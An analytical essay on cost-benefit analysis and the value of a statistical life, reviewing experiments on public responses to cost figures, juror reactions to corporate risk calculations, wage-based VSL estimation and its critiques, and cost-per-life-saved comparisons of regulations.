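Sunstein's argument compares ordinary judgment with analysis done well, but analysts can make some of the same mistakes, such as focusing on what they can count. In *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Posner and Sunstein (2017) complain that agencies struggle to quantify moral values and on important occasions ignore them, even though people may care deeply about them. An effect that an analyst leaves out of the total counts as zero. Neglected harms are especially likely to be left out, because people rarely measure a harm that few have noticed.

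Psychologists disagree about how serious the problem is. *The Limits of Cost-Benefit Calculation* (2010) argues that cost-benefit analysis may be best under "closed-world assumptions", roughly that the analyst already knows all the options and their possible consequences. These assumptions almost never hold, and without them the analysis "often substitutes counting for thinking". *In Favor of Clear Thinking* (2010), a commentary on the other side of the debate, recommends keeping the analysis and including moral rules in it.

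Anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting number, is another possible source of error. Suppose the last pollution limit cost $1.2 billion and new equipment would cut the cost of the next one to $700 million. An analyst who starts from the old figure and adjusts it down might estimate $1 billion. But past costs are often the best evidence available, so a critic may be unable to tell whether the analyst was anchoring or being cautious until industry has paid the actual cost.

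Analysts can also be overconfident. For the accident that would kill 2 million people, an analyst might put the chance between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 5,000, which makes preventing it worth between $1 billion and $4 billion. If the evidence allows anything from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000, the value could be anywhere from $20 million to $20 billion. An official who sees only the narrower range may trust it more than a hunch without much more reason to.

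Kahan and Slovic add that experts have cultural worldviews too. Analysts can reply that they write their assumptions down, so a critic can find a doubtful number, change it and see whether the conclusion changes, which nobody can do with an intuition.

### Predictions to check

If Sunstein is right, people who receive cost-benefit figures should respond more to the number of deaths and the probability of harm than people who do not. They should also become more willing to act on overlooked harms and less willing to act on exaggerated ones. Christiansen's objection suggests that most of the improvement should come from seeing the number of deaths, and that adding a dollar value should help little. Kahan's theory implies that people with opposing worldviews will read the same figures differently.

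Researchers can use government records to test other parts of the argument. Sunstein's diagnosis would gain support if spending per death prevented depends mainly on publicity, whereas higher spending to protect people who never accepted the risk could reflect a considered value. If analysts are anchored, their cost estimates would stay too close to old figures, and if they are overconfident, actual outcomes would fall outside their estimated ranges too often. If analysis corrects neglect as well as panic, it should sometimes lead governments to strengthen a weak proposal or adopt a protection that no campaign had demanded.

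## Experiments on how people respond to cost-benefit figures

Experimenters have had some success using cost-benefit figures to help people grasp the size of a harm, and mixed results using them to change which policy people choose. Attempts to persuade people that it is acceptable to put a price on lives have mostly met hostility.

### A billion dollars in context

Johnson and Finkel (2022), in *Information effects on lay tradeoffs between national regulatory costs and benefits*, asked 356 Americans from an online panel about a hypothetical rule that would require every car to have a collision warning device. Some participants learned that the rule would prolong 100 lives a year, then named a national cost low enough that they would definitely support the rule and one high enough that they would definitely oppose it. The others learned that the rule would cost $1 billion a year and named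 numbers of lives instead.

Johnson and Finkel took the geometric mean of the two answers as the person's tipping point. Someone who would definitely support the rule at $400 million and definitely oppose it at $1.6 billion has a tipping point of √(400 million × 1.6 billion) = $800 million, which implies that they value each of the 100 lives at $8 million.

Participants then answered again with three aids to understanding the numbers. One was a comparison with real spending, such as the $2 billion or so that Americans spend each year on heart transplants, or the $10 million a year for ejector seats in one type of fighter jet, which save about two pilots. Another restated the totals in familiar terms, so that $1 billion became about $10 per household. The last compared a small, frequent cost (nearly a penny more on each gallon of gasoline) with a large, occasional one ($105 more on a refrigerator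 that a household replaces every seven years).

After reading these, people who started from 100 lives gave answers implying an average value of $13.8 million per life, up from $4.5 million. Among people who started from the $1 billion cost, the average rose from $1.7 million to $4.4 million.

These averages leave out many of the answers. Johnson and Finkel dropped anyone who failed both attention checks, then any implied value below $10,000 or above $1 billion, which they call implausible, and finally the top and bottom 5% of the remaining values. These exclusions drastically affected the group that started from 100 lives.

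| Group starting from 100 lives | Before the aids | After the aids |
|---|---|---|
| Answers before trimming | 162 | 168 |
| Median value of a life before trimming | $6 | $4 |
| Answers after trimming | 33 | 50 |
| Median value of a life after trimming | $224,000 | $228,000 |
| Mean value of a life after trimming | $4.5 million | $13.8 million |

The median of the trimmed answers hardly moved. The mean rose because the high answers became much higher, and the two means are based on partly different sets of people. Everyone in the study saw the aids before answering again, so reconsidering alone could explain some of the change. The aids still seem to have helped, since in the same group 49% of people raised their value and 33% lowered it, and the share of implausible answers fell from 76% to 61%.

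A value of $6 per life corresponds to a national cost of only about $600, so perhaps many people named an amount closer to what they would pay themselves. In a second study, Johnson and Finkel showed the aids to all 402 participants at the start and asked the 105 who gave implausible answers to explain them. Of these 105, 95 had set the value too low, about a third had failed at least one attention check, and about half gave no explanation. But 17 people whose answers valued a life at less than $10,000 chose the explanation that life is infinitely precious and cannot be equated to a sum of money.

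Those 17 people presumably did not know what their answers implied. The mistake is especially easy to make when people start from a cost of $1 billion, because demanding more lives in return feels like caring more about lives, but it implies a lower value for each one. The two studies are decent evidence that context improves people's answers, but weak evidence of what they think a life is worth.

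### When analysis changes a choice

Someone can understand a number better and still want the same policy. In *How Do Different Sources of Policy Analysis Affect Policy Preferences?*, Jacobsen tested directly whether cost-effectiveness findings change which policy people choose. In 2017, 1,443 Americans on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, chose between two policies in each of five areas. For example, they chose between a carbon tax and a biofuel standard, and between housing vouchers and public housing. A control group read only descriptions of the policies. Everyone else also read that research had found one option more cost-effective.

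People chose the more cost-effective option 43% of the time without the research, 55% when it came from a nonpartisan organisation, 49% when it came from a liberal one and 47% when it came from a conservative one. They tended to ignore research from organisations on the other side of politics. This tendency makes it less likely that they were just trying to please the experimenter, since they could have done that whatever the source.

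Jacobsen's participants, however, read only a one-line verdict that Jacobsen had invented, with no costs or benefits, and chose immediately afterwards. The experiment shows that people will defer to an analyst they consider neutral, but the participants had no chance to weigh the analysis themselves.

A German experiment on a real law had a much more discouraging result. The 2023 heating law phases out oil and gas boilers, and many politicians and journalists blamed its unpopularity on poor communication. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Grossmann (2025), in *Public Support for Environmental Regulation*, surveyed 2,668 homeowners and landlords, some of whom first read a short, balanced summary of the law. Those who read no summary got 6.2 of 12 true-or-false questions right, and guessing would have produced 6. The fullest summary added about one correct answer.

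The summary had no measurable effect on support for the law. The average rating of how sensible the law was, on a five-point scale, changed by less than 0.05 points. The summary also didn't affect people's heating plans or how much of €100 they would give to a climate charity, a decision that was carried out for one participant drawn at random. People who considered the environment the government's most important goal rated the law almost 0.9 points higher than others did. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Grossmann conclude that opposition came from people's priorities and not from a lack of information.

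That conclusion may be too broad. The summary covered deadlines, fines and subsidies but did not estimate how much carbon the law would save or whether the savings were worth the cost, which is the information a cost-benefit analysis would add. The effects of learning about the fines and the subsidies may also have cancelled out, because people who knew about the fines tended to like the law less, while those who knew about the subsidies tended to like it more.

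Jiang, Lauletta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Support for Inefficient Environmental Policy Instruments*, tried to correct particular beliefs about costs. They asked a nationally representative sample of 1,817 people in the United States about four policies, each of which would cut power plants' greenhouse gas emissions by 20%. Only 14% supported a tax on consumers, while 27% supported a tax on power plants. Emission standards, which limit how much each plant may emit, were more popular than either tax.

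Economists usually expect the two taxes to affect electricity bills about equally, because companies pass their costs on. Among participants who watched a three-minute video explaining this, 64% thought the taxes would affect monthly bills by similar amounts (within $5 of each other), compared with 43% of the control group and 61% of environmental economists. The gap in support between the taxes shrank from 13 percentage points to 2.

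Another video explained that a tax can achieve the same cut in emissions at lower cost than a standard because plants that can reduce emissions cheaply do more of the reducing. It made people rank taxes and tradable permits somewhat higher relative to standards, but its other effects were mostly too small to distinguish from zero. An AI model graded participants' written summaries of the videos and found good understanding in 56% of summaries about passing on costs but only 13% of summaries about efficiency. The efficiency argument may have had little effect because few people understood it.

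Jiang and colleagues also ran the survey on an online panel of people who take many surveys, and the efficiency video worked better with that group. Differences in age, education and politics did not fully explain the gap. Since Jacobsen recruited from a similar population, the 12-point effect of nonpartisan research could well be smaller among the general public.

Information seems to change support for a policy most when it corrects a mistaken belief behind people's views. Many people opposed the consumer tax because they thought it would raise their bills more than the alternatives would. By contrast, probably few German homeowners opposed the heating law only because they had the deadlines wrong.

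Correcting a belief can also weaken support for acting on a harm. The video about passing on costs made people less supportive of standards and of taxes on power plants, because they realised they would pay for those too. When people could choose how far to cut emissions, they wanted a cut of about 13% under a standard but only 1% or 2% under a consumer tax, where the cost was obvious. Presenting costs and benefits together makes both easier to see, and for a harm that people already neglect, the costs might make the stronger impression. But neither video described the benefits of cutting emissions, so the experiment could not test whether describing them would offset this effect.

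### Punishing a company for calculating

In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after six people suffered severe burns in a Chevrolet Malibu. The jurors had heard about a 1973 memo in which an engineer valued a life at $200,000 and concluded that preventing fuel fires was worth about $2.20 per new car. The plaintiffs said moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 per car. One juror complained that people were "just like numbers" to the company.

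In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), the economist Kip Viscusi asked whether a better analysis would have protected such a company. Almost 500 people eligible for jury service read about a carmaker that had declined to change an electrical system. The change would have prevented ten expected deaths at a cost of $40 million, or $4 million per death. Courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and participants decided whether to add punitive damages. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) reports the following results, including one from a later study with 206 people.

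| What the company had done | Median punitive award |
|---|---|
| No cost-benefit analysis | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, the road safety agency's figure | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer that the company ignored (later study) | $3 million |

With no analysis, 85% of participants favoured punitive damages, and neither version of the analysis reduced that share. The company that followed the government's method faced the largest award, even though the change would have failed the government's test at $3 million per life.

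Differences in what the companies knew can explain part of this result. The company that did no analysis thought the risk was insignificant, whereas a company that did one knew how many people it expected to die. Jurors may reasonably punish a known danger more severely than an underestimated one. This difference cannot explain why the award rose from $3.5 million to $10 million, because both of those companies had calculated the risk. Viscusi suggests that the higher value of life served as an anchor, and that jurors felt they had to exceed it to make the company take safety more seriously.

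The psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on taboo trade-offs offers another explanation for the hostility. A taboo trade-off sets something people hold sacred, such as a life, against something ordinary, such as money. In an experiment Tetlock and others published in 2000, a hospital director could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a young boy or on the hospital's other needs. Participants thought worse of the director if he deliberated at length, even if he saved the boy in the end. When he had to choose which of two boys to save, a choice Tetlock calls a tragic trade-off, they respected him more for taking his time.

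If jurors regard a risk analysis as a taboo trade-off, a company cannot redeem itself by doing the analysis more carefully. Robert MacCoun, replying to Viscusi's study, thought the finding should surprise nobody after the Ford Pinto scandal. Ford had rejected an $11 change to each car that it expected could prevent almost 200 burn deaths. MacCoun thought the jurors' reaction reflected a clash of values, not only bias.

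Tetlock has also argued that people accept such decisions more readily when the choice is presented as one between some lives and others. An official might therefore meet less resistance by explaining that the same money would prevent more deaths elsewhere. That would fit Christiansen's view that the dollar value adds little. But this prediction remains untested, because none of these experiments compared people who saw only the number of deaths with people who also saw a dollar value for those deaths.

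Viscusi's scenarios are also an unusually hard test of whether people accept pricing lives, because in every one the company had declined to pay for safety. In the Malibu case, Viscusi calculates that at $7 million per life, preventing the fires would have been worth about $77 per car, enough to justify moving the tank. People might be much less hostile to a price on life if an agency used it to justify protecting them.

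### From volunteers to officials

Of the people studied in these experiments, judges are the most like officials. *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* (Viscusi, 2001) found that state judges had more accurate beliefs about risk than potential jurors and were less inclined to demand that a risk be eliminated entirely. An earlier study of almost 100 judges, *How Do Judges Think About Risk?* (Viscusi, 1999), found that they placed reasonable implicit values on life but still made systematic errors, particularly about events with a small probability and a large loss. Experience with evidence seems to help least with such events, for which formal analysis should be especially useful.

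Unlike people answering a ten-minute survey, a minister has staff to do the arithmetic and weeks to question it. Even with explicit formulas for setting damages, few of the 353 potential jurors in Viscusi's *The Challenge of Punitive Damages Mathematics* reached the correct amounts, and many abandoned the formula for a number from a lawyer or a news report. Education may also help, since the efficiency video that Jiang and colleagues tested changed the policy rankings of college graduates but not of other people. Surveys of the public may therefore understate how well officials can understand an analysis.

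The experiments are a poorer guide to what officials will do with cost-benefit analysis. Survey participants face no consequences for their choices, while officials have to consider the law, their superiors and the voters. Voters come from the same population as Viscusi's jurors, and fear of how voters will react could discourage officials from commissioning an analysis or discussing one openly.

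Something like this may have happened in the car industry. Viscusi argues that earlier jury awards had taught carmakers to stop doing systematic safety studies, and General Motors' 315-page report on its faulty ignition switches, which had caused at least 13 deaths, mentioned none. That omission does not prove his claim, because the company also discouraged employees from discussing safety problems and even told them to avoid the word "defect".

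## How deaths are priced, and the objections

Most of the evidence for a VSL comes from wages. If a dangerous job pays more than a safe job that is otherwise the same, the difference shows what workers want for taking the extra risk.

### From wages to a value

No two jobs are otherwise the same, so economists use regression, a statistical method for estimating the effect of one factor while holding others constant. Viscusi (2017), in *Best Estimate Selection Bias in the Value of a Statistical Life*, gives the usual equation, which is roughly

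ln(wage) = β₀ + β₁ × fatality rate + β₂ × other characteristics + error

The other characteristics include the worker's background, the type of job and the region. If the fatality rate is measured in deaths per 100,000 workers a year, β₁ is approximately the proportional increase in pay when that rate rises by one.

Suppose β₁ is 0.002 and the average wage is $30 an hour. One more death per 100,000 workers then adds 0.2% to pay, which is 6 cents an hour, or $120 over a working year of 2,000 hours. Dividing $120 by 1/100,000 gives a VSL of $12 million.

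Six cents an hour is hard to detect among everything else that affects pay, and the risks are hard to measure too. *Compensating Differentials for Occupational Health and Safety Risks* (Kniesner and Viscusi, 2022) puts the average risk in US private industry at 1 death a year per 25,000 workers. The rate for mining is almost four times as high, but clerical workers in mining are much safer than the average American worker. Early studies often assigned the same risk to everyone in an industry. Newer ones use a federal census of fatal work injuries to match workers to risks by industry and occupation.

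Researchers have also used choices outside work to estimate the value of preventing a death. One team estimated $10.5 million from what car buyers paid for air bags, while another estimated $1.54 million (in 1997 dollars) from states' decisions to let people drive faster even though more would die.

### Asking people directly

Surveys instead ask people what they would pay for a small reduction in risk, or have them choose between options that differ in risk and price. They can cover cancer, pollution and retired people, whereas wage studies mostly cover accidents to people with jobs. But these surveys are prone to the same scope insensitivity as the survey about birds.

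The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) recently reviewed both kinds of study. Its *Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates* treats three features as signs of a good survey: it states the risk people start from, uses visual aids, and tests whether payments respond to the size of the risk reduction. Answers can also change a lot over time. When researchers repeated a survey on cancer risks after five years, the value of a statistical life (VSL) had risen by 41%. In China, the VSL rose 25-fold in 11 years, which is more than income growth would normally explain.

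### The official figures

The US Department of Health and Human Services uses a central value of a statistical life of $14.1 million for 2026, with a low of $6.6 million and a high of $21.5 million (Kearsley 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). The Department of Transportation uses nearly the same value, $14.2 million for 2025, in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated). EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives a default of $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which analysts update to the year of their analysis. OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* suggests only $8.5 million for the United States, in 2022 dollars.

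The health department's range is wide enough to change decisions. The delayed pollution limit costs $1.2 billion. At a 3% discount rate, its benefits are about $0.7 billion using the low value and $1.6 billion using the central one.

### What could be wrong with the figures

A wage premium measures how much extra pay workers want for taking a risk only if they know about the risk. Kniesner and Viscusi argue that they know enough, and cite a study in which chemical workers' estimates of their risk matched the industry's injury rate. They add that not every worker has to understand the risk, because wages depend mostly on workers who are nearly indifferent between taking a job and refusing it. This is reasonable evidence about injuries, which workers see fairly often, but weaker evidence about a 1 in 25,000 risk of death, because people in experiments are bad at distinguishing small probabilities.

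Workers also need to be able to refuse dangerous work. In *Risk without reward*, Dorman and Boden (2023) reject the idea that higher wages fully compensate workers for danger. The Economic Policy Institute, which published their critique, puts the US rate of fatal work injuries at six times Britain's, a gap that the mix of industries cannot explain. That comparison doesn't show whether American workers receive extra pay for the danger. *The Effect of Local Area Unemployment on Compensating Wage Differentials*, by Bender and Mridha, provides more direct evidence that the risk of unemployment lowers the wage premium for dangerous work, sometimes by a lot, presumably because workers who fear losing their jobs cannot hold out for more.

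Firms that find safety expensive also tend to hire the workers who mind risk least. The extra pay those workers accept may therefore understate what other people would want for taking the same risk.

Some researchers doubt that the method can isolate the premium. Lavetti (2023), in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*, describes "persistent credibility challenges". Studies that follow the same workers over time remove some errors, such as those from unobserved differences in skill, but have revealed others. Among 1,025 published estimates that Kniesner and Viscusi report, the median is $9.7 million, but the top 5% exceed $35 million and the bottom 5% are below −$1.7 million. A negative value means workers in the more dangerous jobs earned less.

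Publication bias probably pushes the average up. Researchers and journals are less willing to publish estimates near or below zero, so the imprecise estimates that do get published tend to be those that came out high by chance. Statisticians can use this pattern to estimate the average without the bias. Viscusi did so for all 1,025 estimates, and again for the single estimate that each of the 68 studies treated as its best.

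| Estimates used | Mean VSL as published | Mean VSL after correction |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,025 estimates | $12.0 million | $8.1 million |
| The best estimate from each study | $12.2 million | $3.5 million |

Viscusi prefers the first row and concludes that agencies can rely on the literature. He thinks researchers introduce a further bias when they choose a best estimate, perhaps because they favour one that agrees with earlier work. That is plausible, but using the first row means trusting the many variants that researchers ran as checks more than the results they believed. The choice of row matters for the undelayed pollution limit, which passes only if the VSL is at least $6 million. Publication selection bias may be worse in surveys, where *Publication Selection Biases in Stated Preference Estimates* attributes about 90% of the mean published value to it.

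Ignorance of danger and weak bargaining power would usually make the official figures too low, while publication bias would make them too high. Nobody has shown that these errors cancel out.

### Is a life for sale?

Some critics object to pricing lives at all, and better data would not satisfy them. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis: An Ethical Critique* (1981), the political scientist Steven Kelman argued that pricing something can reduce its worth in people's eyes, because declaring a thing "not for sale" is one way of valuing it. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people value things in different ways, such as respecting persons and loving friends, and that willingness to pay captures only how they value commodities. Heinzerling and Ackerman apply the objection to risk. They argue that if a life has infinite value, the value of a one-in-a-million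 chance of losing it is also infinite, not $6.30.

People do not behave as if a life had infinite value. They drive across town for dinner, accepting a small risk of death for a modest pleasure. A government that treated every risk of death as infinitely bad would also have no way to choose between two such risks.

Officials implicitly set a price on preventing a death whenever they decide on a policy like this, even if they refuse to state one in their report. If they reject the undelayed pollution limit, they decline to spend $6 million for each death prevented, and if they adopt it, they treat preventing a death, along with anything else the limit achieves, as worth at least that much.

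That is a good answer to anyone who thinks governments can avoid the trade-off, but it does not fully answer Kelman. Although an observer can work out the $6 million afterwards, the officials may have been paying partly to protect people who never agreed to the risk, as with the hypothetical factory limit.

### Citizens, consumers and consent

The philosopher Mark Sagoff asked students about a commercial ski development in a nearby wilderness. As citizens they opposed it, but they planned to ski there if someone built it. Heinzerling and Ackerman, who retell the example, see no contradiction. The students' spending on skiing would be a misleading guide to what they thought the public should do. In the same way, a worker's pay reflects a private bargain, so it doesn't show how much danger the worker thinks society should allow.

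Students in a classroom give up nothing by opposing a resort, however, so their answer does not tell officials how much they would give up to stop it. Surveys can get closer to a citizen's judgment by asking about trade-offs for the whole country, as Johnson and Finkel did. Such surveys also partly address the complaint that people asked about their own safety have no chance to value other people's lives. But adding concern for others can count the same benefit twice. Suppose a neighbour values cleaner air at $10 and has to pay $10 for it. Someone who cares about the neighbour's overall welfare has no reason to want the purchase, because it leaves the neighbour no better off. Only a specific concern for the neighbour's safety adds to the benefit.

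The objection about consent is harder to answer. A construction worker agreed to take the job, though Anderson points out that workers may accept danger because they feel obliged to support their families. People who breathe a factory's smoke agreed to nothing, so using the worker's price for them assumes a bargain they never made. Defenders can reply that the people who pay for a rule did not consent either, including the 20,000 workers who might each lose $60,000. No policy for 200 million people can have everyone's agreement, so some imposed costs are unavoidable, but this doesn't show that imposed and accepted risks should be priced the same.

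### Rich and poor, old and young

Richer people can pay more for safety. The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors* uses 3,870 estimates from 49 countries and finds that the VSL rises roughly in proportion to income. If analysts applied this finding literally, they would count cleaning the air as less worthwhile in poor neighbourhoods than in rich ones.

US agencies avoid that result within the country by using the same average value for everyone, but this can hurt the people it is meant to help. Suppose a poor household would pay $5 for a reduction in risk that the agency values at $10. If the rule raises the household's bills by $8, the analysis shows a gain of $2, but the household loses $3 by its own valuation. The household clearly benefits from the higher figure when somebody else pays.

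The OECD recommends scaling the VSL by income between countries, and its average for the world is $2.7 million. Scaling by income may suit a poor country deciding how much of its own money to spend on safety. It is much harder to defend when rich countries' emissions kill people in poor ones, and the OECD accepts that a single value may be appropriate for policies on climate change or shared air pollution.

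Another approach is the income weighting that Cordes wanted to keep out of agencies' main results. The usual formula is

weight = (median income / household income)^η

The exponent η reflects how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. The withdrawn 2023 version of Circular A-4 set it at 1.4. If the median income is $80,000, a dollar counts as $2.64 for a household with an income of $40,000 and as 38 cents for one with $160,000. Applying these weights to an average VSL can correct for low income twice, because the $10 in the example is already twice what the poor household would pay.

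Valuing lives differently by age has caused more public anger. In 2003 the EPA used a lower value of a statistical life (VSL) for people over 65 in an analysis of air pollution, and agencies have avoided this "senior discount" since the outcry that followed. The 2003 Circular A-4 tells agencies not to vary the VSL by age, but suggests that they also consider reporting the value of the years of life saved, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*.

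Valuing years of life instead of deaths can bring back the discount for older people. Kearsley divides $14.1 million by 23.1 years, a 40-year-old's remaining life expectancy discounted at 3%, and gets $611,000 per year. Giving an 80-year-old five more years would then be worth about $3 million at most, compared with $14.1 million for preventing any death. Supporters can argue that saving 40 years of life achieves more than saving five. But people's choices don't support a fixed price per year. Kniesner and Viscusi report that the VSL rises and then falls over a lifetime, much as spending does, whereas a fixed price per year would make it fall from the start of adult life.

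By contrast, the Consumer Product Safety Commission's 2024 guidance doubled the VSL for children to about $26 million as a check on its main results. The Commission withdrew the guidance in 2026, objecting in the Federal Register that the evidence came from only four surveys, including ones of parents in Milan and Orlando, and that a person's VSL would halve at 18. The OECD also advises against adjusting the VSL for age, because the evidence is too weak.

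### Why the price fails for large risks

A VSL of $10 million implies that a person would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. Multiplying in the same way gives $1 million for a 10% risk, which overstates what most people would pay because they do not have that much money. Multiplying also understates the compensation a person would demand to accept a high risk of death, because money is worth little to someone who will probably not live to spend it.

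A simple model gives an idea of the size of the errors. Suppose a person has $1 million, including future earnings, gets satisfaction w^0.1 from wealth w while alive, and gets none from money left behind. For tiny risks, this person's VSL is $10 million. The most they would pay to remove a risk p is the sum x that leaves them equally well off:

(1,000,000 − x)^0.1 = (1 − p) × 1,000,000^0.1

The least they would accept for taking on the same risk is the sum c for which

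(1 − p) × (1,000,000 + c)^0.1 = 1,000,000^0.1

| Risk of death | VSL × risk | Most they would pay | Least they would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $96,000 | $106,000 |
| 10% | $1 million | $651,000 | $1.87 million |
| 50% | $5 million | $999,000 | $1.02 billion |

The exact figures depend on the formula for satisfaction. If extra wealth could raise satisfaction only up to some ceiling, no sum could compensate for a large enough risk. But the errors run in the same directions under ordinary assumptions, and at 1% the errors in this example are still small.

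This problem hardly matters for most regulations, since the EPA says its rules typically reduce yearly risks by no more than 1 in 1,000. But for a disaster that might kill a tenth of the population, an analyst would have to decide whether people should pay to remove the danger or whether those who create it should pay for permission. The second sum could be several times the first, so the objection about consent could greatly change the price put on the risk.

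### Effects that nobody has priced

Companies usually know what new equipment costs, but pricing an illness takes research. Until that research is done, an analysis may describe the illness but leave it out of the total. An agency can also remove a price, as the EPA did in 2026 for deaths from fine particles and ozone. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* criticises that decision.

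Even a harm that researchers have measured can disappear in this way. Suppose a pollutant lowers the IQ of each of a million children by a tenth of a point. At about $9,000 per IQ point, a figure Heinzerling and Ackerman cite with disapproval, the loss comes to $900 million. Without that price, an analyst would count none of it. Pricing can therefore help analysts count harms that people overlook, provided that someone has measured them first. Kniesner and Viscusi note that data on diseases from long exposures at work are very limited, because illness appears years later and usually has several possible causes.

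When no credible price exists, analysts can use break-even analysis to work out how large an uncertain benefit would have to be to justify a known cost. At a VSL of $10 million and a discount rate of 3%, the delayed pollution limit's priced benefits fall about $90 million short of its costs. To make up the difference, its unpriced benefits would have to be worth about 45 cents to each of the 200 million people it protects. An official can sensibly judge whether fewer asthma attacks and clearer skies are worth that much, but only if the analyst has listed those benefits.

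## Comparisons of cost per life saved

Economists have ranked safety measures by their cost per life saved to find out how unevenly governments spend money on preventing deaths. Supporters of cost-benefit analysis often cite these rankings as evidence that governments protect people from the wrong things. Critics reply that many of the costly rules ranked never took effect, and that discounting makes others look worse than they are.

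### From steering columns to formaldehyde

Morrall compiled the best-known table in *A Review of the Record* (1986), while working as an economist at OIRA. He found 44 federal rules with reasonably complete figures. Agencies had adopted 26 of them, were still considering 10 and had rejected 8. He started from the agencies' forecasts, lowered the benefits where they looked inflated, and discounted both costs and deaths at 10% a year. The entries below are from his table, *The Cost of Various Risk-Reducing Regulations Per Life Saved*, and are in 1984 dollars.

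| Rule | Status in 1986 | Deaths prevented a year | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible steering columns (1967) | adopted | 1,300 | $100,000 |
| Air bags or automatic seat belts (1984) | adopted | 1,850 | $300,000 |
| Chloroform and similar chemicals in drinking water (1979) | adopted | 322 | $300,000 |
| Asbestos at work (1986) | adopted | 75 | $89.3 million |
| Arsenic at work (1978) | adopted | 12 | $92.5 million |
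| DES, a growth hormone, in cattle feed (1979) | adopted | 68 | $132 million |
| Formaldehyde at work (1985) | proposed | 0.01 | $72 billion |

The formaldehyde rule would have prevented one death a century. Among the adopted rules, four on car design accounted for three-quarters of the 5,381 deaths prevented each year.

Studies available to Morrall estimated willingness to pay at $400,000 to $9.7 million per death prevented. Ten of the adopted rules cost $19 million or more per death prevented, and he thought these very likely wasted money. All ten targeted cancer, and together they prevented only about 200 deaths a year.

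None of the adopted or proposed safety rules cost more than $2.8 million per death prevented. Their median cost was $500,000, compared with $37.6 million for cancer rules. Morrall calculated that at those medians, $1 billion would save 2,000 lives through safety rules or 27 through cancer rules.

Morrall traced much of the gap to the law. Congress had asked for "reasonable" or "practicable" safety standards, but it had asked for something close to absolute protection from health hazards. Agencies that issued expensive cancer rules may therefore have been following Congress's instructions, although Congress could have been reacting to public alarm.

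Another study, reported in Reason's *The Price of Life* (1994), found similar costs for EPA decisions. It put the cost per life saved at $49 million for a ban on asbestos and $51.5 million for rules on 19 pesticides.

### The estimate of 60,000 lives

Tengs and colleagues at Harvard extended the comparison beyond regulation in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995). They gathered figures for 587 measures, including vaccinations, fire prevention and limits on toxic chemicals, and calculated the net cost of each per year of life saved. The median was $42,000 overall, but $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxins.

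Tammy Tengs and John Graham, who later headed the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, then asked how many more people the same money could save. *Dying Too Soon* (1997), Tengs's report for the National Center for Policy Analysis, explains the method. Screening every black newborn for sickle-cell disease, for example, would cost $226,876 a year and save 961 years of life. Hospitals already screened about 80% of them, so the researchers counted $181,501 as spent and 769 years as saved.

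Tengs and Graham repeated this for 185 measures with national data. The measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. They then imagined spending the same money on the cheapest ways of saving a year of life until it ran out, which would have saved 1,230,000 years. They put the gain at about 60,200 lives a year, which works out to between 10 and 11 years of life each.

One such gain could come from moving money out of controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants, which cost $5.4 million per year of life saved. If these controls lost $45,000, the people they protect would lose about three days of life in total. The same money would pay to screen the remaining 20% of black newborns, which would save 192 years of life.

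However, no official could make that transfer directly, because the plants' owners pay for the emission controls, while families, insurers and taxpayers pay for screening. Ackerman (2005) points out in *Priceless Benefits, Costly Mistakes* that when the government drops a rule, the industry keeps the money. To carry out Tengs and Graham's plan, the government would have to tax the plants or find the money elsewhere.

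Companies pass some of the cost of regulation on to people who could have spent the money on their own health or safety. *Death by Regulation* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2017) uses this to estimate how much a rule can cost per life saved before it increases the overall risk of death. Because people spend only part of their income on staying safe, that limit should be well above the VSL. This is a reason to avoid extremely expensive rules, but it doesn't show that the money is available for screening.

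The calculation also assumes that extending a measure to more people costs no more per person than hospitals and agencies already spend on it, which may be optimistic. According to Tengs, doctors already advised 80% of pregnant smokers to quit, and the other 20% could be harder to reach.

### Rules that never took effect

Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, checked what had happened to the environmental measures. Of the 90 in Tengs and Graham's calculation, only 11 had taken effect. Another 31 were bans on asbestos products. The EPA had never imposed ten of these bans, and a court had overturned the rest in 1991. No agency had proposed the most expensive measure in the larger study, a control on chloroform from paper mills that was listed as costing $99 billion per year of life saved.

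Cancelling a rule that was never in effect saves no money. Tengs said the calculation had assumed no spending on only 20 of the 185 measures, so it must have counted some spending on at least 59 environmental measures that the EPA had never put into effect. Tengs replied that experts the team interviewed had said some companies might have acted without a rule. Heinzerling thought this implausible for such expensive controls. Heinzerling (2003) complained that Tengs had still not disclosed the rates assumed.

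The mistake may have had only a modest effect on the total. Tengs put spending on all 139 government regulations in the data at $4.1 billion a year, less than a fifth of the $21.4 billion. Even if all of that spending was imaginary and would have gone to measures costing $100,000 per year of life, removing it would reduce the gain of 638,000 years by only 41,000. The reduction would be smaller if those measures cost closer to $600,000, Tengs's cut-off for measures worth funding.

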